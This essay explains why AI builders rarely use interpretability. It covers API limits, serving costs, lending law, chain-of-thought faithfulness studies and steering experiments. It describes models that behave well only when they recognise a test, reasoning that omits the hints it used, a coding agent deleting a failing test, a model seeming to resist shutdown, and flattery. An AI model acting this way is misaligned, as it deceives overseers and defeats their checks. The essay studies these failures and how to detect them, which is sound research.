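OpenAI could write a test for sycophancy because GPT-4o flattered people whether or not it was being tested. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would be much harder to catch. This is already a practical concern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had a simple version of this problem. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly during them, but let the cars emit far more on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed this. Training might produce a similar rule in a language model, without a programmer writing it, by rewarding good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

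Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of every hundred real conversations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, its builders should see about ten failures. If it recognises 95% of them, only the other 50 can reveal the problem, and the builders have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. If it recognises every test, they will see none, however many tests they run.

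Builders who prefer testing can reply that they could make their tests more realistic or monitor what a model does in real use. Researchers caught Volkswagen this way, by measuring emissions on the road without reading the software. These methods work best for faults that people can see. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was flattering them, but they might take months to notice that a model was adding subtle security flaws to their code. Reading the model's chain of thought may help, but only as far as it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

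Krakovna suggested another approach in 2018. To find out whether an AI system would resist being switched off, researchers could check whether it has an internal representation of the off-switch and whether that representation affects its decisions, rather than waiting for it to resist. She presented this as a possible use of interpretability and did not claim that anyone could yet do it reliably.

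Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, he would invest in "a massive amount of adversarial behavioral testing", with large teams of people and AI systems looking for weaknesses. He would rely on these teams for his main judgements in the near term, which puts him closer to the sceptics than the rest of his essay suggests. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

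This is a smaller risk for most builders than for the companies that train frontier models. A model that predicts loan defaults from a table of numbers cannot distinguish a test row from a real applicant's, so its builders should worry more about mistakes like the one with asthma. A company that builds its chatbot on somebody else's frontier model is in a harder position, because the model may well be able to distinguish a test from a real customer, but the company has only an API and cannot examine the activations to find out.

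## The explanation that builders lack access, time and incentive

A company without access to a model's internals might badly want to study them, and might even employ someone who knows how to train a probe. A lack of access, time or incentive can lead builders to neglect interpretability whatever they believe about it. These obstacles are easier to measure than beliefs, because many show up as missing data, slower responses or computing bills.

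### What an API returns

When a developer sends a loan application to a closed model, the response contains an answer, a count of the billed tokens and sometimes a summary of the model's reasoning. The developer can't use probes, SAEs or steering, because these require access to the model's internal activations.

The response may also contain the full reasoning, encrypted. Anthropic includes it so that the developer can send it back with the next message and Claude can continue from where it stopped. OpenAI does the same for developers who do not let it store their conversations. A bank could therefore store the full reasoning behind every refused loan on its own servers and still be unable to read it.

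Anthropic says it returns summaries to prevent misuse, and its customers now see less than they used to. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models include the summary by default, but newer models do not. The first few lines of the summary are more detailed, which Anthropic calls particularly helpful for improving prompts.

Developers who use Claude can also miss out on log-probabilities without noticing. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude instead. The service ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns an empty field without an error message. OpenAI's reasoning models do return an error, and at least a few developers wanted log-probabilities enough to ask about it in a forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*

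Even experiments on inputs and outputs have become harder. Developers could once lower a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, so that the same prompt usually produced much the same answer. OpenAI tells developers to remove this setting for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's compatibility service rejects any value below 1 for recent Claude models. If a developer changes one fact in a loan application and gets a different answer, the cause may be random variation.

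Suppose a model approves an application 60% of the time, but 50% of the time when the applicant's postcode is changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need to run each version nearly 400 times. Testing ten facts this way would take over 4,000 requests. If changing a fact reverses the answer almost every time, a handful of runs would be enough, so these experiments are still practical for finding large effects.

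### Access through someone else's servers

Developers have some ways to study activations without running their own servers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools for studying very large open-weight models. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, and shared computers elsewhere run it on the model.

Goodfire's Ember service was closer to an ordinary commercial API. It ran models such as Llama 3.3 70B and let customers inspect and steer SAE features. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, and named Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, among its users. According to API Evangelist's directory entry *Goodfire*, the company is now folding Ember into a broader platform called Silico.

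Ember offers a rough test of whether lack of access holds developers back. If it were the only obstacle, many of them should have moved to a service like this. Two named customers are little evidence of how many did. Low demand would not show that builders have no interest in looking inside models, since some might have stayed away because their product needed a stronger model than Llama. Most teams in the case studies by Pan and colleagues used closed models, so better access would have meant changing the model their product depended on.

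### Running white-box methods on live traffic

A company that serves an open-weight model itself has access to the model's internals, but it still has to fit white-box methods into the software that serves the model. Many companies use vLLM, an open-source program. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) introduced a plug-in because the standard version did not let people read or change important internal states.

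The difficulty arises partly because vLLM saves money by processing many customers' requests together. A single table of activations may contain part of one customer's question next to a word of another customer's answer. Requests join and leave constantly, which changes the order of the rows, so an engineer running a probe has to work out at every step which row belongs to which customer. Khatri also warns that in Llama-type models, the obvious way of reading a layer returns only part of the activations most probes use. The program would keep running, but the probe would score the wrong numbers.

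Khatri's library handles both problems, but it relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it supports only one minor version at a time. It also stops responses slightly more slowly on vLLM than in a simpler setup, and at least one more token usually appears after the probe triggers.

Speed has been another obstacle. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) measured how much white-box methods lengthen the average wait between tokens. Serving software normally records the long sequence of operations that produces a token, then replays it on the graphics processor. Research tools such as TransformerLens and NNsight interrupt this sequence with their own code, so the main processor has to start each operation separately. OrigaMI instead includes the white-box method's operations in the recording.

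| Method and software | Increase in the wait between tokens |
|---|---|
| Steering one layer, TransformerLens | 443% |
| Steering one layer, NNsight | 154% |
| Steering one layer, OrigaMI | 1.2% |
| SAE on one layer, OrigaMI | 2.6% to 9.1% |
| SAEs on five layers, OrigaMI | 13.5% to 42.8% |

If a model normally takes 20 milliseconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. Steering one layer would increase that to about 54 seconds with TransformerLens and 25 seconds with NNsight, but only 10.1 seconds with OrigaMI. The comparison is a little unfair to the older tools, which are meant for research. EasySteer, which already worked with vLLM, was about as fast as OrigaMI for simple steering, though more complicated steering could cut its output by up to 39%.

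These engineering problems seem to be shrinking quickly. In April 2026, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* described earlier methods as largely incompatible with realistic use of models above 10 billion parameters, which usually run on several GPUs. By July, Blum and colleagues had run their method on a model with 123 billion parameters. All these papers present new software, and researchers who do that have a reason to emphasise how bad the old software was, but the measured slowdowns are large enough to matter to anyone serving customers.

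These tools also come close to testing whether builders neglect white-box methods because they lack resources or because they don't need the methods, since the tools reduce the resources needed to run them without making them any better at catching faults. Blum and colleagues used random steering vectors for some models because they were measuring speed. The software is too new for anyone to know whether more companies will now adopt these methods, and OrigaMI is a prototype that its makers say needs better isolation between methods before a company relies on it.

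### Training the tools and repeating the work

An SAE also costs money before any customer uses it. It is trained on a model's activations, which take up far more space than the text that produced them. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, a 2024 recruitment post from Anthropic, reports that the company's early work on a small model used 100 billion data points of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

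The team had to shuffle this data so that the SAE would not learn patterns from the order of the data. At first, it split the job among many machines, but each machine had to read all the data, which eventually took days. The team later had each machine shuffle a share of the data and distribute it among smaller files, repeating this until each file fitted in one machine's memory. Solving this old computing problem taught the researchers nothing about language models, but they could not continue until they had done it.

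Newer methods need less storage. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) found that training on the same stored activations several times could reduce the space needed by a factor of 8 to 64. If the same reduction had been possible in Anthropic's early project, its 100 terabytes would have shrunk to between 1.6 and 12.5.

The computing cost can be modest for a small model. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports training one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, in about 29 hours on four A100 GPUs. That is about 116 GPU-hours, or $232 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. An SAE for a slightly smaller model took 352 GPU-hours on the same text, so the cost is hard to predict from model size alone.

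Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one SAE per layer as standard. If each SAE took 116 GPU-hours to train, the full set would take 3,248 GPU-hours, or about $6,500. A company could easily afford this, though frontier models are vastly larger. For a team with a small model, paying people who can train the SAEs and interpret their features would probably cost more than the computing.

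Builders have to redo much of this work when the model changes. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and a newly trained model may represent the same information in a different direction. Anthropic's current guide covers six versions of Claude Opus alone, from 4.5 to 5.5, which suggests how often frontier models change.

Builders who rely on testing also have to repeat work when they change models, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next. But they can run their old tests on the new model immediately. Builders who use a probe can keep the labelled examples but must collect new activations and refit the classifier. Those who use an SAE may have to retrain it and work out what its features mean from scratch. The methods that are meant to give the most detail therefore lose the most value at each update. A company running an open-weight model can avoid some of this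 work by keeping the same model for longer, but it then misses improvements in newer models.

### Who pays and who benefits

Inside a company, the people who would benefit from a white-box method may not be the people who deal with the problems it causes. Suppose a safety team wants to run a probe on a chatbot and stop any response it flags. Khatri warns that when vLLM waits for a probe's result, every request in the batch has to wait, including those from customers whose conversations nobody is checking. The team that runs the servers would get complaints about slow answers, while the safety team would get credit for the attacks it stopped.

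SAEs also take up memory. In one test by Blum and colleagues, a set of five used 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. The system could handle about 35 requests at once with the SAEs running, and about 50 after switching them off and reclaiming the memory. An infrastructure manager whose job is to serve more customers per GPU would need a good reason to give up that capacity.

Somebody also has to decide what happens when the probe fails. If the probe takes too long, Khatri's library can either let the response continue, which may release a harmful answer, or stop it, which may cut off an innocent customer. If no team is clearly responsible for both mistakes, the safest decision for an individual engineer may be not to install the probe.

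This account of company incentives is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Many respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had trouble fitting explanation methods into existing work, though most of them were academics. Nobody seems to have studied how release schedules or promotion criteria affect the use of interpretability. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, good test results outweighed some expert testers' doubts, which suggests how such pressure might work. An interpretability finding that is hard to express as a score could easily be outweighed in the same way.

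Anthropic has gone much further than most companies by giving interpretability its own team. In 2024 the team had 18 people, was trying to hire at least five senior engineers, and expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks to progress in the field. A start-up with 18 employees is unlikely to assign even one of them to interpretability full time, and may not need to if a test can find the same faults that interpretability work would.

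### Why findings seldom leave the field

Researchers also have little incentive to show that their methods are useful in practice. Orgad and colleagues argue that reviewers may accept a paper for a new method without evidence that anyone could use it, yet dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Moshkovitz and colleagues found that most explainability papers offered a new method and few included a user study, which is consistent with this complaint.

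Other areas of machine learning have benchmarks that quickly show whether a new method works better than an old one. Interpretability researchers have fewer agreed tests, so they can more easily keep working on something that helps nobody. They also often study small models, or how a model chooses a single next token, even though a builder's customers receive whole paragraphs. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

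Orgad and colleagues define an actionable finding as one that leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. They judge work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well that action has been tested. "This could help safety research" would score badly on both. In one of their better examples, researchers estimated which training demonstrations were making a robot perform worse, removed them, and matched or beat the best previous results with 33% of the original data.

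They offer a six-step checklist for researchers who want to do more work like this, and explain it further in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026). The guide illustrates the first step with a model that makes up medical facts, and the table extends that example to the other steps.

| Step | What it could mean for a model that makes up medical facts |
|---|---|
| Define a clear goal | Find out why it makes them up and reduce how often it does so, rather than just "analyse attention patterns" |
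| Identify the audience | Decide whether the findings are for the model's developers or for doctors, who need explanations in clinical terms |
| Propose concrete actions | Use a signal in the activations to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer |
| Validate the action | Try it, and count how many wrong answers still get through |
| Use realistic settings | Test a large model that writes full answers to real medical questions |
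| Apply practical measures of success | Compare it with better prompts or further training, try it on other models, and check for side effects |

A builder would find papers written this way much more useful. The last step, checking whether the method beats something an engineer already knows how to do, matters most to an engineer with a deadline. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that it does. They also want researchers to check whether a finding carries over to other models without having to be rediscovered, which would reduce the work of updates.

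However, the checklist gives researchers more work and does not by itself change what journals and conferences reward. It also cannot give API developers access to activations. Emphasizing immediate use can discourage research driven by curiosity, which the researcher David Bau defends because nobody can yet predict which methods will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues discuss his objection and agree that such work should continue. They want usefulness to be one common measure of success rather than a condition for every paper.

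The paper is an argument by interpretability researchers about their own field, and they did not survey builders about what would make them adopt a method. If builders do not need interpretability, presenting its findings better will make little difference.

### Lenders who must give reasons

Unlike most builders of AI systems, lenders have a legal incentive to explain their models' decisions. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific main reasons. Telling an applicant that their score was too low is not enough. Lenders therefore explain refusals routinely, even if the people who build their models have no interest in explanation.

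The regulation's official commentary describes some simple ways to choose the reasons. Working by hand, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income, 10 for debt and 15 for payment history, and the averages are 35, 40 and 35. The shortfalls are 5, 30 and 20, so the lender would list debt first and payment history next.

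A notice like this gives the applicant true but limited information. The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and it suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A bank could meet the duty by ranking SHAP scores without learning whether its model relies on a strange combination of inputs. A dishonest lender could also manipulate SHAP to produce notices that conceal the real reason.

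The law may do more to help people understand a model before it goes into service than after a lender uses it to refuse someone. A lender that knows it must give reasons can choose a model whose reasons are easy to find, as FICO did with logistic regression. At some of the banks that Hong and colleagues studied, builders and compliance staff had to justify every input in writing. A builder who cannot explain why a customer's postcode belongs in the model may remove it.

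Banking supervisors have encouraged this kind of scrutiny. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. They expected banks to have each model's assumptions and limits challenged by knowledgeable people who had not built it. This gave someone inside the bank the job of questioning the model and the standing to do so. But the agencies also accepted that a bank might not see the inner workings of a model it had bought, and in that case they allowed it to rely more on black-box methods, such as changing the inputs and comparing the results with other models.

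Lenders differ from chatbot companies in many ways, so the law alone can't explain why they examine their models more closely. They often train their own models on tables of data, where explanation takes little effort and a simple model may work nearly as well as a complicated one. A fairer test would compare how closely a bank examines its loan model and the model it uses to target advertisements. The same staff could build both with similar data, but the bank would have to give reasons only for refusing a loan. If it examined both models equally closely, the legal duty would probably not be the main cause of that scrutiny.

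European law covers more kinds of decision. Orgad and colleagues point to the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and gives people a right to human intervention. They also write that the EU AI Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems", a category that includes credit scoring. That is a generous reading of the article they cite, which entitles a person affected by certain decisions to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An organisation could often provide this without knowing how the model works inside. Another article of the Act is more relevant to builders, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output.

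Most of the Act's duties for systems such as credit scoring were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. On either timetable, it is too early to tell whether the duties make builders study their models or just write more documents. Sengupta and colleagues argue that industry has so far responded to the prospect of regulation mainly by training models to give better outputs, leaving their internal logic alone. They have ties to AryaXAI, which sells explainability tools and would gain from stricter demands.

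Language models could make the American duty to explain loan refusals much harder to meet. Under the commentary to Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered. A lender that let a closed language model decide on loans could ask the model why it refused an applicant and would probably get a clear and sensible answer, but to comply, the lender would need to know that the answer was true.

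## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

The lender might look for the true reason in the model's chain of thought. This is the easiest substitute for interpretability for people building products on language models, because reading it takes no special software or training. A developer who reads "debts are 45% of income, which is over the limit, so refuse" will naturally think they know why the model refused the loan.

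The reasoning a model writes can affect its answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so once the model has written that debts are 45% of income, it can use that figure. But the answer also depends on the application itself, through activations that never appear as text. The applicant's postcode could push the model towards refusing before it writes a word, and the sentence about debt could then justify a decision the model would have reached anyway. Training doesn't rule this out, because developers mostly reward reasoning models for correct answers, and a model can answer correctly without accurately describing how it did so.

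### The hint experiment

Researchers can check for this without looking inside the model. They plant an influence in the prompt and see whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, since those are the ones where the hint seems to have mattered.
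4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. If its reasoning mentions the hint on 50 of those 200, the model scores 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, because reasoning that didn't use the hint doesn't need to mention it.

The score needs a correction because models sometimes change their answers by chance. If 40 of the 200 switches would have happened without a hint, omitting the hint from the reasoning was correct in those cases. That leaves about 160 switches caused by the hint, which raises the score to about 31% (50 out of 160).

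Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning task. In one version, they showed the model worked examples in which the correct option was always A. Biases like this one reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations consistently failed to mention them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models. It also describes later cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

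Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested several kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. On exam-style questions, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that reward models, which score a model's responses during training, make responses less faithful. This may be because "I chose C since the user seemed to want it" looks like a bad answer, even when it is true.

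*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models. The table puts the three sets of results together.

| Study | Model | How often it acknowledged a hint it had used |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| *Lie to Me* | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest average) | 40% |
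| | DeepSeek-R1 | 67% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest average) | 75% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%, 59% and 67% in studies that used different hints and different ways of judging the reasoning, so a builder can't treat any of these figures as a fixed property of the model.

How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me*, models acknowledged hints about how their answers would be graded 74% of the time on average, and hints involving unethical information 73% of the time, but acknowledged pressure to be consistent only 34% of the time. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged 96% of the grading hints it used but only 24% of the hints that invited it to agree with someone. The paper suggests that the grading and unethical hints are too explicit for a model to explain away easily.

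Builders probably most need to discover the less obvious influences on a model's answer, which its written reasoning may leave out. For example, a chatbot that gives an employee the wrong holiday allowance may repeat the mistake later in the conversation because of its earlier answer. Its reasoning might then cite the holiday policy and never mention the earlier answer.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

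A weakness of the experiment is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. A hint that a professor favours C might lead a model to consider C more closely and write down a good argument for it. That argument could really have led to the answer, but the experiment would count the reasoning as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the professor.

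How much an omission matters depends on why someone is reading the reasoning. An engineer looking for an arithmetic mistake needs the written steps to be ones the model actually used, but may not care why it tried them. A lender explaining a loan decision also needs to know what else affected it. If changing the applicant's postcode would have reversed the decision, a notice that mentions only debt is misleading, even if the model did consider debt.

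Even a high score would not prove that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, because the model could acknowledge every planted hint and still leave out an influence that no researcher had thought to plant.

### The case for reading it anyway

A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so if a problem needs a long series of steps, the model may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that on sufficiently difficult tasks the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation.

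Suppose a bank asks a model to work through 60 transactions and charge a fee whenever the balance falls below zero. Each fee changes the next balance, so the model can't skip to the end. If it writes the balance after every transaction, it is probably using those figures. A developer who runs an open-weight model could check by changing a balance halfway through from $140 to −$140 and letting the model continue. If the final balance doesn't change, the model wasn't relying on what it had written.

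In July 2025, 41 researchers published the best-known defence of reading the chain of thought, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argued that developers can watch this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accepted that this would miss some misbehaviour, as every other known oversight method does, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. They also called the opportunity "fragile" and asked companies to consider how their training decisions might damage it.

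The paper's authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks are both among them, though they disagree about how much to expect from mechanistic interpretability. People with quite different views of white-box methods could therefore agree that a model's written reasoning was worth reading while it remained available.

Barez, Wu and colleagues were more critical in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, published at about the same time. They argued that people should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer unless they have other evidence that it is faithful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is an author of both papers. The papers are compatible because Korbak and colleagues were defending monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines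 monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

A model's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a coding agent writes that it can't fix a bug and will delete the failing test instead. An engineer who reads this knows to check whether the test is still there, even if the text is a very incomplete account of the agent's computation.

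Much everyday debugging works this way. If the holiday chatbot's reasoning quotes last year's policy, an engineer can look at the search results and confirm that the search found the wrong document. The engineer uses the reasoning to decide what to check and doesn't have to trust it. Google DeepMind researchers similarly read Gemini's reasoning to find out why the model had seemed to resist being shut down.

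Builders can also measure some of what they need with fairly little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes using a standard prompt to have a capable language model rate written reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Builders can use these ratings to identify obviously inadequate reasoning, but not to establish that reasoning is faithful, since a made-up justification could also be clear and complete.

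### Newer models can do more without writing it down

The argument that hard tasks force a model to show its steps depends on what counts as hard, and that changed considerably in 2026. AISI tests this by giving models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

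Another group reached a similar figure using a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task would take a person if the model can complete it half the time without written reasoning. For Astra, the answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because most of the tasks were too easy for the model. The same group had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

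Most questions customers ask a chatbot would take a person far less than 40 minutes. Someone in human resources could look up a holiday allowance in two minutes. If Astra can answer such questions without writing anything, any reasoning it does write may have played no part in the answer. The argument from necessity still applies to longer work, such as an agent spending hours on software. However, these tests show what a model can do without written reasoning, so they don't prove that it ignores its reasoning when it does write some.

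OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals. In OpenAI's tests, a second model reads the reasoning and answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, which closely resemble the hint experiment, the researchers change something in the prompt, and the second model has to judge from the reasoning whether the change influenced Astra's answer.

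The score combines two rates by multiplying them. If the second model correctly identifies 80% of the answers that the change influenced, and correctly clears 90% of those it did not, the score is:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A second model that labeled every answer as influenced would correctly identify all the influenced answers but mislabel all the others, so it would score zero.

Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, which gave the second model less evidence. When OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed.

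Two tests, one of them about health questions, gave different results. In these, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers even when it wrote at length, while its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Turpin and colleagues found the same failure in 2023 in models far less capable than Astra. A builder reading the reasoning would see a sensible argument and have no reason to look further.

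In the same health test, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the change to the prompt more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A builder could therefore learn more from what Astra told the user than from its written reasoning, though most people would expect the opposite.

The comparison may also be slightly unfair to Astra, because the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, may be better at interpreting reasoning written in its own style. But AISI's independent testing points in the same direction. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

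The decline seems to come partly from making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models did more without written reasoning when their initial training had made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also make a model better at following instructions about what its reasoning should contain. Written reasoning is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer if the model can change that reasoning on request.

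OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect. Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper that called the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile, contributed to OpenAI's work while he was there. Lindsey raised much the same concern when explaining Anthropic's change of priorities.

### Whether training can restore it

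The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that rewards models for revealing more in their reasoning. The training made the models' behaviour easier to predict from that reasoning, whether or not the reasoning had previously become less informative. The paper links these gains to improvements in faithfulness, but says further work is needed to find out whether they last through more training.

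It also distinguishes three ways in which reading the reasoning can fail, and a lender could encounter all of them. The text may omit the postcode, mention it in a form nobody can follow, or mention it clearly to a reviewer who still draws the wrong conclusion. Better reviewers can solve the third problem and perhaps the second, but not the first, because the text doesn't contain the information they need.

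*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them made the model easier to monitor. A lender, for example, could ask the model whether the postcode had affected the decision. But the same model would write the answer, so the lender would have to check that too.

### What this means for builders

A builder who treats the chain of thought as an explanation is making much the same mistake as the data scientists who accepted a plausible SHAP chart. These experiments tested models, so they don't show how many builders make this mistake. They do show that the written reasoning may leave out the factor that decided the answer, and that a reader often can't tell when it has.

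Unlike the researchers, developers who use a closed model's API can't read the original text of the reasoning. If the summary they get from Claude doesn't mention the postcode, they can't tell whether it was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary.

A team that upgrades from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may get better answers but less informative reasoning. Its usual tests would probably measure only the answers, so the team might keep reviewing the reasoning in the same way without noticing that it had become less useful.

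Builders can still run the hint experiment on their own product. A lender could change only the postcode in a set of applications, see whether the decisions change, and check whether the model's stated reasons ever mention the postcode. This works through an API because it needs only the model's output, although detecting a small effect would take many runs. The test would show whether the postcode mattered and whether the stated reasons could be trusted on that point, but not why the model had come to use postcodes.

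OpenAI no longer wants to depend on written reasoning alone. It says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave as intended. It is investigating alternatives, including methods that monitor activations. Its API customers could not run those methods themselves.

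## Do methods that look inside a model beat simpler ones?

Monitoring activations is worthwhile only if it does something that reading a model's text or changing its prompt cannot. Researchers spent years improving white-box methods without carefully checking whether they offered this advantage. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave the best-known account of what happened when researchers did check, in a December 2025 explanation of why it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks.

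The team now judges its work by what it calls proxy tasks, which have measurable results today and stand in for goals that nobody can test yet. For example, researchers would like future models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. They can't try this on models that don't exist, but they can check whether a method stops a current model from acting as though it's being tested.

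### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. At first it measured progress by how closely an SAE reproduced a model's activations while using few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make an SAE useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

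The team learned more when it tested SAEs on a practical task. Probes built from a few readable SAE features mostly did not handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than plain probes, although the team had predicted they would. To see the reasoning behind the prediction, suppose a bank trains a plain probe on emails to detect customers in financial difficulty, then uses it on phone transcripts. The probe may have learned something about how people write emails, whereas a probe that relied on a feature for debt should keep working. Other researchers found that SAEs were better at detecting personal information, but they did worse when all the text was in English.

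SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). They did better when researchers did not know what to look for. For instance, they helped to show that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing.

Nanda concluded that SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations, but did worse than linear probes and simple steering when researchers already knew the concept they wanted to detect or change. The team made SAE research a lower priority because the method did not seem useful enough to justify the field's effort. Most builders who monitor a product know what they want to detect, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, so on this evidence a linear probe is the better first choice. An SAE would suit an engineer who has seen a model do something strange and has no more explanations to test.

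### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

One of the team's two main examples is a success for white-box methods. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Claude could also tell when a language model had written the text of a test, which ruled out most of the easy ways to make the tests more convincing.

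Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead tried to suppress the recognition itself. The simplest version of the method needs only two prompts, one that describes a test and one that describes a conversation with a real user. Researchers run both through the model and subtract one set of activations from the other. Suppose two of the activations are (3, 1) for the test prompt and (1, 2) for the real one:

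(3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

This difference is a rough direction for "this is a test". If the activations during a later test are (4, 0), subtracting the direction gives (2, 1), which is much closer to the model's activations with a real user. When Lindsey's team steered Claude this way, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that SAE features related to evaluations became active more often as training went on, and they steered with those features as well as with pairs of prompts. The features helped show what was happening inside the model, but they were no better than the subtraction at suppressing it.

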